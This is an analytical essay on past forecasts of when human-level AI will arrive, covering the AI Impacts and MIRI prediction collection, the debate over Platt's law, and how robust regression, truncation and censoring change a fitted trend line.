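Collectors can add to the bias by recording only one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. The original collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also contained several predictions of exactly seventy years, from a group whose members apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors recorded everyone who chose the first answer and no one who chose the others. AI Impacts tried to correct such cases, but some can't be corrected. For example, if ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AI by then will mention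 it, but those who expect it in 2080 probably won't.

AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, since survey respondents have less reason to speak only when they have something exciting to say. The AI researchers whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers' statements in the collection. Attendees at a 2009 AGI conference gave 2040, compared with 2033 for the matching statements. Respondents to a survey of people mostly outside the field gave a date 23 years later than the matching statements, but the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed gave one two years earlier. From these rough comparisons, AI Impacts concluded that publication bias makes the median public prediction too early by less than a decade.

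A bias that made every forecast too early by the same amount would not change the slope. But the bias in this collection probably changed over time, which would affect the slope. No prediction from before the 1990s had a horizon of more than fifty years. In the early decades of computing, sceptics tended to argue that AI was impossible, so Wang and Potter had no date to record. Later sceptics were more willing to say "in a century or two", which could be recorded. Forecast years would then move later on the graph even if sceptics had become slightly less sceptical.

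The collection has no predictions by AGI researchers from before 2000, but they made about a third of the later ones. Their median minPY was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers, so their arrival pulled the predicted dates earlier. Sceptics pushed the dates later when they began naming them, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

A 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser describes, is direct evidence that the early public statements were unrepresentative. In the survey, 42% of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years, while all six of the collection's predictions from before 1980 had horizons of less than thirty years. A graph of public statements therefore leaves out the more pessimistic views of the time.

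### Earlier and later predictions compared

The only published figure for a trend in AI Impacts' version is a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a statement and its horizon, measured to the minPY. The statement year therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in horizons, and with about sixty predictions, chance alone would often produce a correlation that large. Taken at face value, the positive correlation means that horizons grew slightly, which corresponds to a slope slightly above 1, so these forecasts receded a little faster than they would under Platt's law. However, the late forecasts that distort the averages can also distort a correlation.

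A comparison of medians is safer, because a forecast of 3012 affects a median no more than a forecast of 2110 does. AI Impacts split the predictions at the year 2000, a cutoff its researchers chose without looking for one that suited the data. The horizons were similar in the two groups, and the share of forecasters who expected AI within a given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance. The median predicted date moved from 2024 to 2042, and Platt's law predicts this pattern of later dates with unchanged horizons.

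The separate groups, however, didn't all move in this way:

| Group | Predictions before 2000 | Median minPY | Predictions from 2000 | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 0 | – | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 7 | 1988 | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 8 | 2031 | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 3 | 2036 | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 18 | 2024 | 41 | 2042 |

AI researchers' median date moved 63 years later, while the futurists' did not change. The samples are too small to show that Platt's law doesn't apply to futurists. But much of the movement in the whole collection depends on seven early AI researchers, most of whom wrote in the field's first decades, when two more decades of work seemed enough to build advanced AI.

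Any long-run trend depends heavily on the same few early forecasters. All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than thirty years. If half of all horizons were that short, the chance of this would be one in 64, so the early predictions probably were more optimistic than those that followed. But six predictions are weak evidence for the early part of a trend, particularly as some early forecasts are less solid than they look. Darrach's entry comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which he quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused Darrach of inventing quotations. Muehlhauser also re-examined Herbert Simon's famous 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage Simon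 expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, so it isn't clear that he was forecasting human-level AI.

After the early optimists' predictions, the search found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. The rest of the collection dates from the following two decades and isn't very varied. Muehlhauser assigned 46 of the 65 predictions to three sets of people: 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to the people whom Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's interviews therefore account for more than a third of the predictions, and because they span only two years, they reveal very little about a trend by themselves.

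Muehlhauser suspects that the collection also reflects the social circle of the people who made it. MIRI paid for the search, and its website LessWrong published most of Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was one of the 1990s futurists. When his readers checked his remark about how forecasters in general behave, their data came largely from people around him. If machine-learning researchers had done the search, they might have found a rather different set of forecasts.

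### The line on the graph

The argument over these data began in December 2021, in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much seemed to depend on whether Platt's law was true, and posted one of AI Impacts' graphs. He thought that if forecasters had typically predicted AGI in ten or sixty years, Yudkowsky would have had less reason to be suspicious of Cotra's estimate of thirty, because there would have been no common habit of predicting thirty years for her to fall into.

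Matthew Barnett, another commenter, drew the line for Platt's law on the graph and judged the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards he would apply to a law that was half a joke. He had not yet fitted anything, and had only seen that many points lay near the line. That is reasonable evidence about the typical horizon, and AI Impacts had found a median horizon of thirty years. It is much weaker evidence about the slope, because most of the points come from only two decades, and a flatter line through the middle of them might have looked just as good. Charlie Steiner made a similar point in reply. He thought the data were barely adequate even from 1994 onwards, and estimated a median horizon of about 35 years since then.

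Holden Karnofsky disagreed with Barnett in a longer response to Yudkowsky's essay. He expected a real trend line to lie above the Platt's law line and not particularly close to it, so that someone following the trend in 2020 would have put AI more than thirty years away. If so, Cotra's estimate of thirty-two years didn't match past forecasts as neatly as Yudkowsky had implied.

To check, Barnett fitted a least-squares line and agreed that it "doesn't look great for Platt's law". As Karnofsky had predicted, the line implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put advanced AI more than thirty years away.

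This result weakens the case against AI forecasting less than it may appear to. A line above Platt's in 2020 shows that the forecast dates were, on average, more than thirty years away. Those dates could still have been moving later, and AI Impacts' correlation suggests that in these data they moved by more than a year per year. Karnofsky and Barnett were arguing about whether thirty was the right number. Barnett's fit doesn't support the view that forecasters name a fixed year and stick to it.

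Barnett then pointed out that least squares is "notoriously sensitive to outliers", because squaring the errors gives the most weight to the points farthest from the line. The standard remedy is a robust fit, but he said he was doing something cruder and "super arbitrarily" dropping every prediction later than 2100. The new line was closer to Platt's law, and he said it didn't look "absolutely horrible" for the law. The remaining predictions had a median horizon of 25 years.

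He posted both fits as graphs without stating the slopes, which limits what they establish. Together they show that whether this collection supports Platt's law depends on a minority of late forecasts. They can't show which conclusion is better, because that depends on whether the late dates are mistakes, artifacts of how the predictions were coded, or the sincere opinions of people who think AI is very hard. The collection seems to contain more than one of these. The cut also affected some groups more than others. The median date among outsiders since 2000 was 2101, so the cut removed about half of their predictions. It can have removed hardly any from AGI researchers, few of whom looked more than 75 years ahead.

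The typical forecast horizon changed less than the fitted line did. It was 30 years in AI Impacts' version, about 35 by Steiner's estimate for the period since 1994, and 25 after Barnett's cut, which could only lower it. The middle forecaster in this collection placed AI about three decades away, however one treats the late forecasts.

Scott Alexander retold the exchange in Astral Codex Ten in February 2022. In his version, Karnofsky had objected that people who look at the graph are "covertly removing outliers". Karnofsky had mentioned only the trend line, and Barnett had brought up outliers, but Alexander's explanation is probably right. Someone who judges a scatter of points by eye follows most of them and ignores the few at the top, as a robust fit would.

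Alexander concluded that forecasts had receded by about a year per year since 1960 but not obviously since 1980, which is about as much as the data can support. The long-run movement is the difference between a handful of early optimists, who expected AI before the end of the twentieth century, and everyone since the 1990s. Nearly all the predictions after 1980 come from a period of about twenty years, in which Platt's law would have moved the typical date by only twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala had noticed that experts' predictions were commonly fifty years apart, and scatter that wide could easily hide a twenty-year shift. Alexander's "not obviously true" therefore leaves open both a fixed date and a receding one.

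### Whether "a few decades" was a bad forecast

Karnofsky had other answers to Yudkowsky that didn't depend on a fitted line. One was that Cotra's report didn't automatically lead readers to thirty years. His own median for transformative AI was forty years away, and he knew several people who had interpreted the report's analysis and arrived at fifteen years or less. This shows that the model doesn't force a particular date on anyone, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's complaint about the model's uncertain inputs, because readers with different intuitions would also reach different dates if they could get whatever answer felt right.

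Karnofsky thought a milder version of the charge would have been fair. One could find it suspicious that the report's date fell within "a few decades", the range forecasters have long found reasonable. He answered that if AI does arrive around the middle of this century, "a few decades" has been a good forecast for the last few decades.

Yudkowsky had treated Moravec's 1988 forecast as a failure that Cotra was about to repeat. Karnofsky read it as a forecast of AI between 2010 and 2020, which would be forty to fifty years too early if AI arrived in 2060, roughly Karnofsky's own median. He still found it impressive, because most people in 1988 believed AI was nowhere near and not worth thinking about. Moravec did even better if Yudkowsky's timeline is right. Karnofsky guessed from Yudkowsky's essay that his median lay between 2025 and 2040, which would make Moravec five to thirty years early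 in forecasting a technology that nobody knew how to build. It is hard to expect AI that soon and also use Moravec's forecast as a warning against forecasts of this kind.

The argument has become stronger since Karnofsky made it, because most forecasters now expect AI earlier than he did then. But it supports the range of dates more than the judgment of the people who chose them. Suppose AI arrives in 2035. Someone who had said every year since 1960 that AI was thirty years away, without looking at the evidence, would have been exactly right in 2005 and within ten years of the truth from 1995 to 2015. Most of the predictions in MIRI's collection date from around those years, so many could turn out to be nearly right even if the forecasters were only repeating a number that sounded reasonable.

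## How one distant forecast moves the fitted line

Barnett's two regressions gave different answers because a few late forecasts can tilt a least-squares line. The effect of a late forecast depends on the year it was made as well as the date it gives, so a forecast of AI in a thousand years can make the fitted date recede faster, make it recede more slowly, or leave the slope unchanged.

### The slope formula

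If t̄ is the average statement year and F̄ the average forecast year, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(F − F̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where Σ means a sum over all the forecasts. The differences t − t̄ add up to zero, so subtracting F̄ from every date has no effect on the total, and the formula simplifies to

b = Σ(t − t̄)F / Σ(t − t̄)²

The slope is therefore a weighted sum of the forecast years. If one forecaster, k, moves her date D years later, the slope changes by

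(t_k − t̄)·D / Σ(t − t̄)²

If one forecaster's predicted date moves D years later, the resulting change in the fitted line's slope can be calculated exactly and has no upper limit as D grows. The slope rises if she made her forecast after the average statement year, t̄, and falls if she made it before. With n forecasts, the line also rises by D/n years at t̄.

An invented example shows how large these changes can be. Suppose that seven people forecast AI, one every ten years from 1960 to 2020, and that each expects it in 25 years. The slope is 1, t̄ is 1990 and Σ(t − t̄)² is 2,800. One of the seven then moves her date 200 years later:

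| Forecast that moves | Change in slope | New slope | Horizon on the line in 1960 | Horizon on the line in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | −20 × 200/2,800 = −1.43 | −0.43 | 96 | 11 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 2010 | 20 × 200/2,800 = +1.43 | 2.43 | 11 | 96 |

In every row, six of the seven people say "25 years" and the seventh gives the same late date. If the late forecast was made in 1970, the fitted line makes AI seem to be getting closer. If it was made in 2010, AI seems to be receding more than twice as fast as Platt's law predicts. If it was made in 1990, the slope stays at 1 but the whole line rises by 29 years.

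### The forecast of 3012

The thousand-year forecast that Grace left off AI Impacts' plot dates from 2012, near the end of the collection, so it raises the slope of the fitted line. How much it does so depends on when the other forecasts were made. A rough approximation of the 59 predictions with a minPY (the earliest year by which a forecaster said AI would probably exist) puts six in 1965, twelve in 1994, eighteen in 2006 and twenty-three in 2012. These counts match the known numbers from before 1980, before 2000 and after 2000. The average statement year is then about 2002, and the sum of squared deviations from it, Σ(t − t̄)², is about 11,600.

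A forecast of 3012 is 970 years later than the 2042 that Platt's law gives. In the stand-in data, those 970 years raise the slope by about 0.86, almost enough to double a slope of 1, and add 32 years to the line's date for 2020. Barnett didn't say whether his first regression included this forecast. If it did, one person's round figure of 1,000 years could explain much of why the line lay so far above Platt's.

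AI Impacts (2015) reported a correlation of 0.13 between statement year and horizon, but a correlation this weak doesn't show that the slope b is near 1. The slope of horizon on statement year equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the horizons and divided by that of the statement years. In the stand-in data, the forecast of 3012 alone gives the horizons a standard deviation of about 125 years, compared with 14 for the statement years. If AI Impacts' figure included that forecast, a correlation of 0.13 would mean that horizons grew by more than one year for each year that passed, and b would be above 2.

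The six earliest forecasts affect the slope even more. They make up a tenth of the stand-in data but contribute 70% of Σ(t − t̄)². If all six had predicted dates thirty years later, the slope would be 0.57 lower. A shift that large is realistic, because many respondents to the 1972 survey gave much longer horizons than these six.

### Methods that resist late forecasts

Least squares is the standard method because it gives the least variable slope of any linear unbiased method when the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Chen's *Simple Linear Regression* states this result, known as the Gauss–Markov theorem. The theorem covers only methods that add up the forecast years with fixed weights. When some forecasts are far later than the rest, other methods can do much better.

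In least squares, each forecast pulls the line towards itself in proportion to its distance from the line, so a forecast 200 years away pulls twenty times as hard as one 10 years away. Robust methods limit or remove the pull of distant points. The example in which the 2010 forecast has moved to 2235 shows how the four common methods below work.

**Least absolute deviations** minimizes the sum of the absolute errors, so a forecast far from the line pulls on it no harder than one nearby. The line F = t + 25 has a total error of 200 years, all from the late forecast. Tilting the line towards that forecast would add more error at the other six points than it removed at the late one, so the slope stays at 1. The result would be the same if the late date were 3012. In some datasets, more than one line has the smallest total error. According to *Steampunk Machine Learning* (Kelly, 2021), the method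 dates from about 1757, a generation before least squares, but was impractical until there were fast computers.

**Huber's method** is a compromise. It treats an error u as least squares does up to a threshold τ, and roughly as least absolute deviations does beyond it:

u²/2 if |u| ≤ τ, and τ|u| − τ²/2 if |u| > τ

A distant forecast therefore affects the fitted line no more than a forecast τ years from it would. In the example, the slope is 1.1 with a threshold of 10 years and 1.2 with a threshold of 20, whether the late forecast is 2235 or 3012. In practice, software sets the threshold from the data. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to divide the median absolute error by 0.6745 to estimate the standard deviation, and multiply the result by 1.345. If the errors are normal, Huber's method is about 95% as efficient as least squares, so using it unnecessarily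 loses little precision.

The Theil–Sen method draws a line through every pair of forecasts and takes the median of the lines' slopes. Seven forecasts make 21 pairs. The 15 pairs without the late forecast all have a slope of 1. The six pairs with it have slopes of −19, 5, 6, 7.7, 11 and 21, but the median of all the slopes is still 1.

**Least trimmed squares** finds the line that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared errors and ignores the rest. If h is 5 in the example, the slope is 1 because any five of the unchanged forecasts lie exactly on F = t + 25. This method drops forecasts based on their distance from the line, whereas Barnett dropped them based on their date.

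Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can move the estimate without limit when replaced with arbitrary values. For least squares, a single point is enough, however large the dataset. The same is true of Huber's method and, as *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) notes, of least absolute deviations. The breakdown point is about 29% for Theil–Sen and up to 50% for least trimmed squares. In *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, however, Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) usually keep about three quarters of the points, which lowers the breakdown point of least trimmed squares to 25%.

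The weakness of least absolute deviations and Huber's method is that "arbitrary values" includes the statement year. Suppose that all seven people say "25 years", but whoever enters the 1960 forecast swaps two digits and types 1690. The table compares that error with two cases of late forecasts:

| Method | Breakdown point in large samples | Slope if the 2010 forecast is 200 years later | Slope if the 2010 and 2020 forecasts are both 200 years later | Slope if 1960 becomes 1690 |
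|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0% | 2.43 | 4.57 | 0.13 |
| Least absolute deviations | 0% | 1 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Huber, threshold 10 years | 0% | 1.1 | 4.96 | 0.13 |
| Theil–Sen | 29% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 5 | 25–50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the typing error, the least-squares line passes within five years of the false point, closer than it comes to five of the six correct ones. Anyone checking the largest errors for mistakes would therefore suspect correct forecasts. Huber's method has the same problem because it "clips the residual but not the leverage factor" (*Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs*, 2026). The residual is a point's vertical error, and the leverage depends on how far the point's statement year is from the average.

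The two late forecasts at the end of the series are a more likely problem than a date of 1690, and they make least absolute deviations do worse than least squares. The Theil–Sen estimate, which is the median slope, is still 1, but only barely. Eleven of the 21 slopes are 1, and one of those is 1 only because both late forecasts moved by the same amount.

Theil–Sen also gives a pair of forecasts made a year apart as much weight as a pair made fifty years apart, though the closer pair provides almost no evidence about a trend. AI Impacts' 65 predictions make 2,080 pairs, and in 253 of them both predictions come from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Pairs from the same year have no slope, so the method leaves them out. A variant gives more weight to pairs made further apart in time.

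Least trimmed squares may discard good data. A forecast with an unusual statement year can be accurate, and Hubert and colleagues distinguish "good leverage points", which follow the pattern of the majority, from "bad" ones, which don't. The six early forecasts in MIRI's collection could well count as bad leverage points if a line through the later forecasts misses them, and the method might then drop the only evidence from before 1980. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) similarly warns that if researchers remove too many points, a regression may no longer describe the relationship they wanted to estimate.

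### The typical forecaster and the average forecast

Least squares extends the mean to a sloping line, and least absolute deviations extends the median. Kelly shows the difference with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 99, which have a mean of 21.8 and a median of 3. Changing the 99 to 999 raises the mean to 201.8 but leaves the median at 3. Similarly, a robust line through forecasts describes the typical forecaster, while a least-squares line describes the average forecast, including the extreme ones.

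It's better to track the typical forecaster when the extreme dates aren't anyone's real opinion. For example, AI Impacts' coding rule gives a minPY of 3000 to someone who said only that AI would exist before then, and that date shouldn't affect the trend. Neither should typing errors or jokes, or perhaps a forecast of exactly a thousand years.

A robust line can be misleading when the late dates are sincere and becoming more common. Suppose that someone asks ten people in each of three years, and that each expects AI in either 25 or 225 years:

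| Statement year | People who say 25 years | People who say 225 years | Median forecast year | Average forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 | 0 | 2005 | 2005 |
| 2000 | 8 | 2 | 2025 | 2065 |
| 2020 | 6 | 4 | 2045 | 2125 |

The least-squares slope is 3. Least absolute deviations, Theil–Sen and least trimmed squares with a quarter of the data dropped all give a slope of 1, which is what Platt's law alone would produce. But four in ten people have come to think that AI is centuries away. If two more in ten join them by 2040, the median will jump to 2265, which the robust line doesn't predict. The average isn't a good summary either, because nobody in 2020 expects AI near 2125. It would be clearer to report the share of people with late dates separately.

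Hubert and colleagues fitted a robust regression to measurements of 56,744 stars and found a large group far from the line. These outliers were valid measurements of giant stars, which are known to behave differently from other stars. The robust fit was useful because it made the group visible, and it would have been a mistake to delete the giants without studying them.

MIRI's collection may contain a similar group. Its very distant forecasts all date from the 1990s or later, probably in part because sceptics had begun to name dates. This change has little effect on a robust line but makes a least-squares line steeper, as it would be if sceptics had become more pessimistic. Neither line can show whether people's opinions changed or only how they expressed them.

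### Testing for 0 and for 1

Even without outliers, a slope from a small collection is uncertain. Its standard error is

SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s² is the sum of the squared vertical errors divided by n − 2. To test whether the true slope could be some value B, one calculates (b − B)/SE and compares it with Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Saylor Academy's *Statistical Inference about Slope* gives this test for any B, but statistics packages usually report only the result for B = 0.

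For AI forecasts, that result shows only whether the data are compatible with a fixed date, so testing Platt's law requires a separate test of B = 1. If one fits the horizons instead of the forecast years, the slope is b − 1 and the package runs this test automatically.

In the seven-forecast example with the 2010 date moved to 2235, the slope is 2.43, with a standard error of 1.43 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 6.1. The test statistic is 1.7 against a fixed date and 1.0 against Platt's law. Neither reaches the 2.57 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven points. The test therefore can't distinguish Platt's law from a fixed date, even though six of the seven people followed Platt's law exactly.

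In that example, the late forecast tilted the line but also widened the standard error, which made the uncertainty obvious. An outlier with high leverage can tilt the line while widening the error much less. Reichel (2025), in *Statically Significant Linear Regression Coefficients Solely Driven by Outliers in Finite-Sample Inference*, simulated 100 points with no relationship between the two variables and got a slope of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.11. Adding one extreme point raised the slope to 1.62 with a standard error of 0.17, which is highly significant. Huber's method reduced the slope to 0.18, which was still significant at the 5% level.

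A result with a small standard error can still depend on a few observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the smallest sets of observations whose removal would overturn published findings in economics. They reversed several results by dropping less than 1% of the data. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. The researchers think such findings should be applied to other populations more carefully, not discarded.

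Broderick and colleagues found that this fragility occurs whenever the effect is small compared with the noise, even without gross outliers. AI forecasts meet that condition. Suppose that people made forecasts evenly over twenty years, and that the forecasts scatter around the line with a standard deviation of fifty years. A standard error of 0.5, barely enough to separate a slope of 0 from a slope of 1, would require about 300 independent forecasts. If people made them evenly over sixty years, 33 would be enough. A few more forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the long-run slope more than dozens from the 2010s.

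### Why the usual p-values are too confident

According to Runestone Academy, the standard test assumes a linear relationship, independent observations, normally distributed responses and equal spread. Collections of AI forecasts probably violate all four assumptions. Nobody can forecast that AI will arrive before the date of the forecast, but some people forecast that it will arrive centuries later, so the errors aren't normally distributed. Non-normality matters less in a large sample, but the slope in MIRI's collection depends largely on six forecasts.

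When forecasters disagree most in the earliest and latest years, the usual formula gives too small a standard error, which makes the slope look more certain than it is. Suppose the 1960 and 2020 forecasts in the seven-point example had a standard deviation of 40 years and the other five had one of 10. The slope's true standard error would be 0.62, but the formula would typically give about 0.4. In MIRI's collection, the early forecasts agree closely and the later ones are widely scattered, so the usual standard error may instead be too large, unless the six early optimists' forecasts understate how much people disagreed at the time.

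The most serious problem is probably that forecasters copy one another. Suppose each of the seven people in the example has three friends who repeat the forecast in the same year. There are now 28 forecasts but no new information. The slope is still 2.43, but the standard error falls from 1.43 to 0.63. The test now rejects both a fixed date (t = 3.9) and Platt's law (t = 2.3), because four people now give the 2235 forecast.

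Real forecasters don't copy each other so exactly, but they read the same books and know what their colleagues think. Scott Alexander once counted in favour of Cotra's report that its date was close to those of surveyed experts and of forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website. He later wondered in Astral Codex Ten whether all of them might be "fudging the numbers" for the same reasons. If so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts.

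### The bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids some of these assumptions. From a collection of 59 forecasts, it draws 59 at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some forecasts appear several times and others not at all. It then fits a line to this new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of slopes is a rough confidence interval. Because each forecast keeps its own statement year and error, the method doesn't require normal errors or equal spread.

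The bootstrap also shows when a slope depends on a single forecast. The forecast of 3012 would be missing from about 37% of the samples, appear once in another 37%, and appear at least twice in the other 26%. In the stand-in data, each appearance raises the slope by roughly 0.9. If the other forecasts were not too scattered, a histogram of the slopes might therefore have a separate hump for each number of appearances.

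The bootstrap works less well for very small collections. With the seven invented forecasts, 34% of the samples omit the late one and give a slope of exactly 1, while 26% include it at least twice. Two copies make up 29% of a sample, about as much as Theil–Sen can tolerate, so even a robust slope may break down in some samples and make the interval too wide. Hubert and colleagues mention a faster bootstrap, designed for certain robust methods, that gives reliable results despite outliers.

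The ordinary bootstrap fails when forecasters copy one another, because it treats four friends who repeat one opinion as four separate pieces of evidence. Analysts can correct for this by drawing whole groups of friends instead of individuals. In the example with 28 forecasts, drawing seven groups of four gives the same slopes as the original seven people. But the analyst has to know who influenced whom and needs a reasonable number of groups. Muehlhauser put most of MIRI's forecasters into only three groups, which is far too few to resample. No form of the bootstrap can add forecasts from the sceptics of the 1960s who never published a date.

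## What happens when late forecasts are cut off

Matthew Barnett deleted every forecast later than 2100 as a quick substitute for a robust fit. Unlike a robust fit, a fixed cut-off removes forecasts because of the dates they predict, which the line is supposed to explain. It also restricts recent forecasters more, since a forecast made in 2020 stays in the data only if it puts AI at most 80 years away, compared with 140 years for one made in 1960.

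### Deleting late forecasts or counting them

Statisticians distinguish truncation, which removes a case, from censoring, which keeps the case but hides its exact value. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) illustrates truncation with a study of obesity that excludes people below a certain weight, and censoring with an insurance adjuster who knows only that a client's loss reached the policy limit. If a forecaster expects AI in 2150, truncation at 2100 removes her forecast from the data, while censoring records it as "after 2100".

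When researchers drop censored cases and fit a line to the rest, as they are often tempted to do, the remaining data are truncated. Greene (2005), in *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions*, warns that this doesn't solve the problem of censoring but "merely moves it to a different modeling platform". Barnett had the exact dates of the late forecasts, so his data were truncated only because he excluded those forecasts.

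Selecting forecasts by statement year would have been much safer than selecting them by forecast year. If the true relationship is a straight line, dropping every forecast made before 1980 makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Dropping forecasts by forecast year does bias the slope, a problem economists also found when studying earnings. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis et al., 2026) describes a 1970s study by Hausman and Wise of how education affects income, which used data only on people who earned less than a set amount. This left out educated people with high incomes, so a line fitted to the remaining data would tend to understate the effect of education on income.

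The closest parallel to cutting off late AI forecasts comes from epidemic data. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, consider a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in the sample who fell ill on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and anyone who fell ill on 31 March in less than five. The later group has a shorter average time to death even if the disease hasn't changed. In the same way, if an analyst deletes forecasts later than 2100, recent forecasters seem to expect a shorter wait for AI than earlier ones did.

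This bias can be large. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the average incubation period of COVID-19 from data that stopped on 20 January 2020. The estimate was 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days after. According to *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, the bias can matter even late in an epidemic if researchers use time as a predictor, because the cut removes many recent cases and hardly any early ones. A line fitted to AI forecasts also uses time as a predictor.

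### A slope made by the limits

Forecasts have a lower limit as well, since nobody predicts that AI will arrive before the date of the prediction. Suppose that forecasters had no shared opinion at all, and their dates filled the space between the statement year t and 2100 evenly. The average forecast year would be

(t + 2100)/2

This average is 2030 for forecasts made in 1960 and 2060 for forecasts made in 2020, so the slope is 1/2. The formula is the same as for the forecaster who was sure that AI would arrive by 2100 but had no idea when. Here the analyst has imposed the 2100 limit, so nobody needs to believe that AI will arrive by then.

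Real forecasts bunch in the first few decades after the statement year, so the limits affect them less. But a slope near 1/2 in a collection cut off at 2100 is still poor evidence about how forecasters behave, because the limits alone can produce it. That slope is halfway between the slopes expected from a fixed date and from Platt's law.

### Three forecasters every ten years

An invented example shows the effect of cutting off late forecasts when forecasters follow Platt's law in the sense that their horizons never change. Every ten years from 1960 to 2020, three people predict that AI will arrive in 10, 25 and 100 years, respectively. The true slope is 1, and the average horizon is always 45 years.

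Cutting off forecasts later than 2100 removes two of the 21, the hundred-year forecasts made in 2010 and 2020. The least-squares slope falls from 1 to 0.56. The fitted line now puts AI 51 years away in 1960 and 25 years away in 2020, instead of 45 years away in both. The cut makes AI seem to be getting closer, even though the three people forecasting in each decade gave the same three numbers of years.

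The cut also changes the result of a significance test. With all 21 forecasts, the slope has a standard error of 0.45, and the test rejects a fixed date (a slope of 0) at the 5% level (t = 2.2). With 19, the standard error is about the same, but the slope is only 1.2 standard errors from 0 and 1.0 from 1, so the test rejects neither value.

On a graph, however, the cut might seem to support Platt's law. The original line is always 15 years above Platt's thirty-year line. After the cut, it is 5 years below Platt's line in 2020 but 21 years above it in 1960. Most points in MIRI's collection of public predictions are recent, so a reader would mainly notice the improved fit at that end. Barnett's line also moved closer to Platt's after his own cut, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, called the claim that forecasts average about thirty years away "true-ish" under the revised fit. A cut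 can bring the recent end of the line near "a few decades" while weakening the evidence that the date moves by one year per year. Without Barnett's slopes, nobody can tell from his graphs how much of this happened in his data.

The choice of 2100 matters too:

| Forecasts dropped | Number dropped | Slope | Horizon on the line in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| After 2110 | 1 | 0.77 | 35 |
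| After 2100 | 2 | 0.56 | 25 |
| After 2080 | 4 | 0.40 | 12 |
| After 2060 | 6 | 0.64 | 12 |
| After 2050 | 7 | 1 | 17.5 |

As the cutoff gets stricter, the slope falls and then rises again, because a cutoff at 2050 is early enough to remove the hundred-year forecasts from every decade. An analyst could get almost any slope from 0.4 to 1 by choosing the cutoff year, and each choice would look like ordinary data cleaning.

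Greene gives a formula for the bias when the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If z is the distance from the line up to the cut-off, measured in standard deviations, the slope of the average surviving forecast is

b × [1 − λ(λ + z)]

λ is the height of the standard normal curve at z divided by the area to the left of z. The factor in square brackets is always between 0 and 1. If the true slope is 1, the average horizon is 45 years and the standard deviation is 40 years, a cut at 2100 gives a local slope of 0.94 in 1960 and 0.59 in 2020. A fixed cut-off year therefore tends to make forecasts that follow Platt's law look more like forecasts of a fixed date. A true slope of 0 stays at 0, so the cut-off doesn't make fixed-date forecasts look like Platt's law.

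Cutting at a fixed horizon has the opposite fault. If an analyst drops every forecast more than 75 years ahead and the rest are spread evenly over those 75 years, the average forecast made in year t is t + 37.5. The slope is 1, so the limits alone produce Platt's law.

### Keeping the late forecasts

Trimming forecasts by their distance from the fitted line avoids the need for a fixed cutoff year. In the example, least trimmed squares with 14 of the 21 forecasts drops all seven of the hundred-year forecasts and gives a slope of 1. But the analyst has to guess how many to keep. With 16, about three quarters, the method must keep two of the hundred-year forecasts, and lines with slopes of 0.46 and 1.54 fit equally well. Keeping only 14 also discards a third of the forecasters, although they are as consistent as the others.

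Censoring loses less information because it keeps late forecasts in the sample as "after 2100". In 2020, the three answers become "2030", "2045" and "after 2100", and the median is 2045 whatever the third person's exact date. The median horizon is 25 years in every decade, so the median date moves later by one year per year. An analyst couldn't change these medians by moving the limit to 2080 or 2150.

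This only works if the fitting method treats the late answers as later than 2100. Entering 2100 for each of them and using least squares gives a slope of 0.90, which is far better than 0.56 but still too low, because the recent late forecasts are held at 2100. Greene shows that recording censored cases at the limit multiplies the slope by the chance that a case is not censored. In the example, 19 of the 21 forecasts are uncensored, and 19/21 is 0.90.

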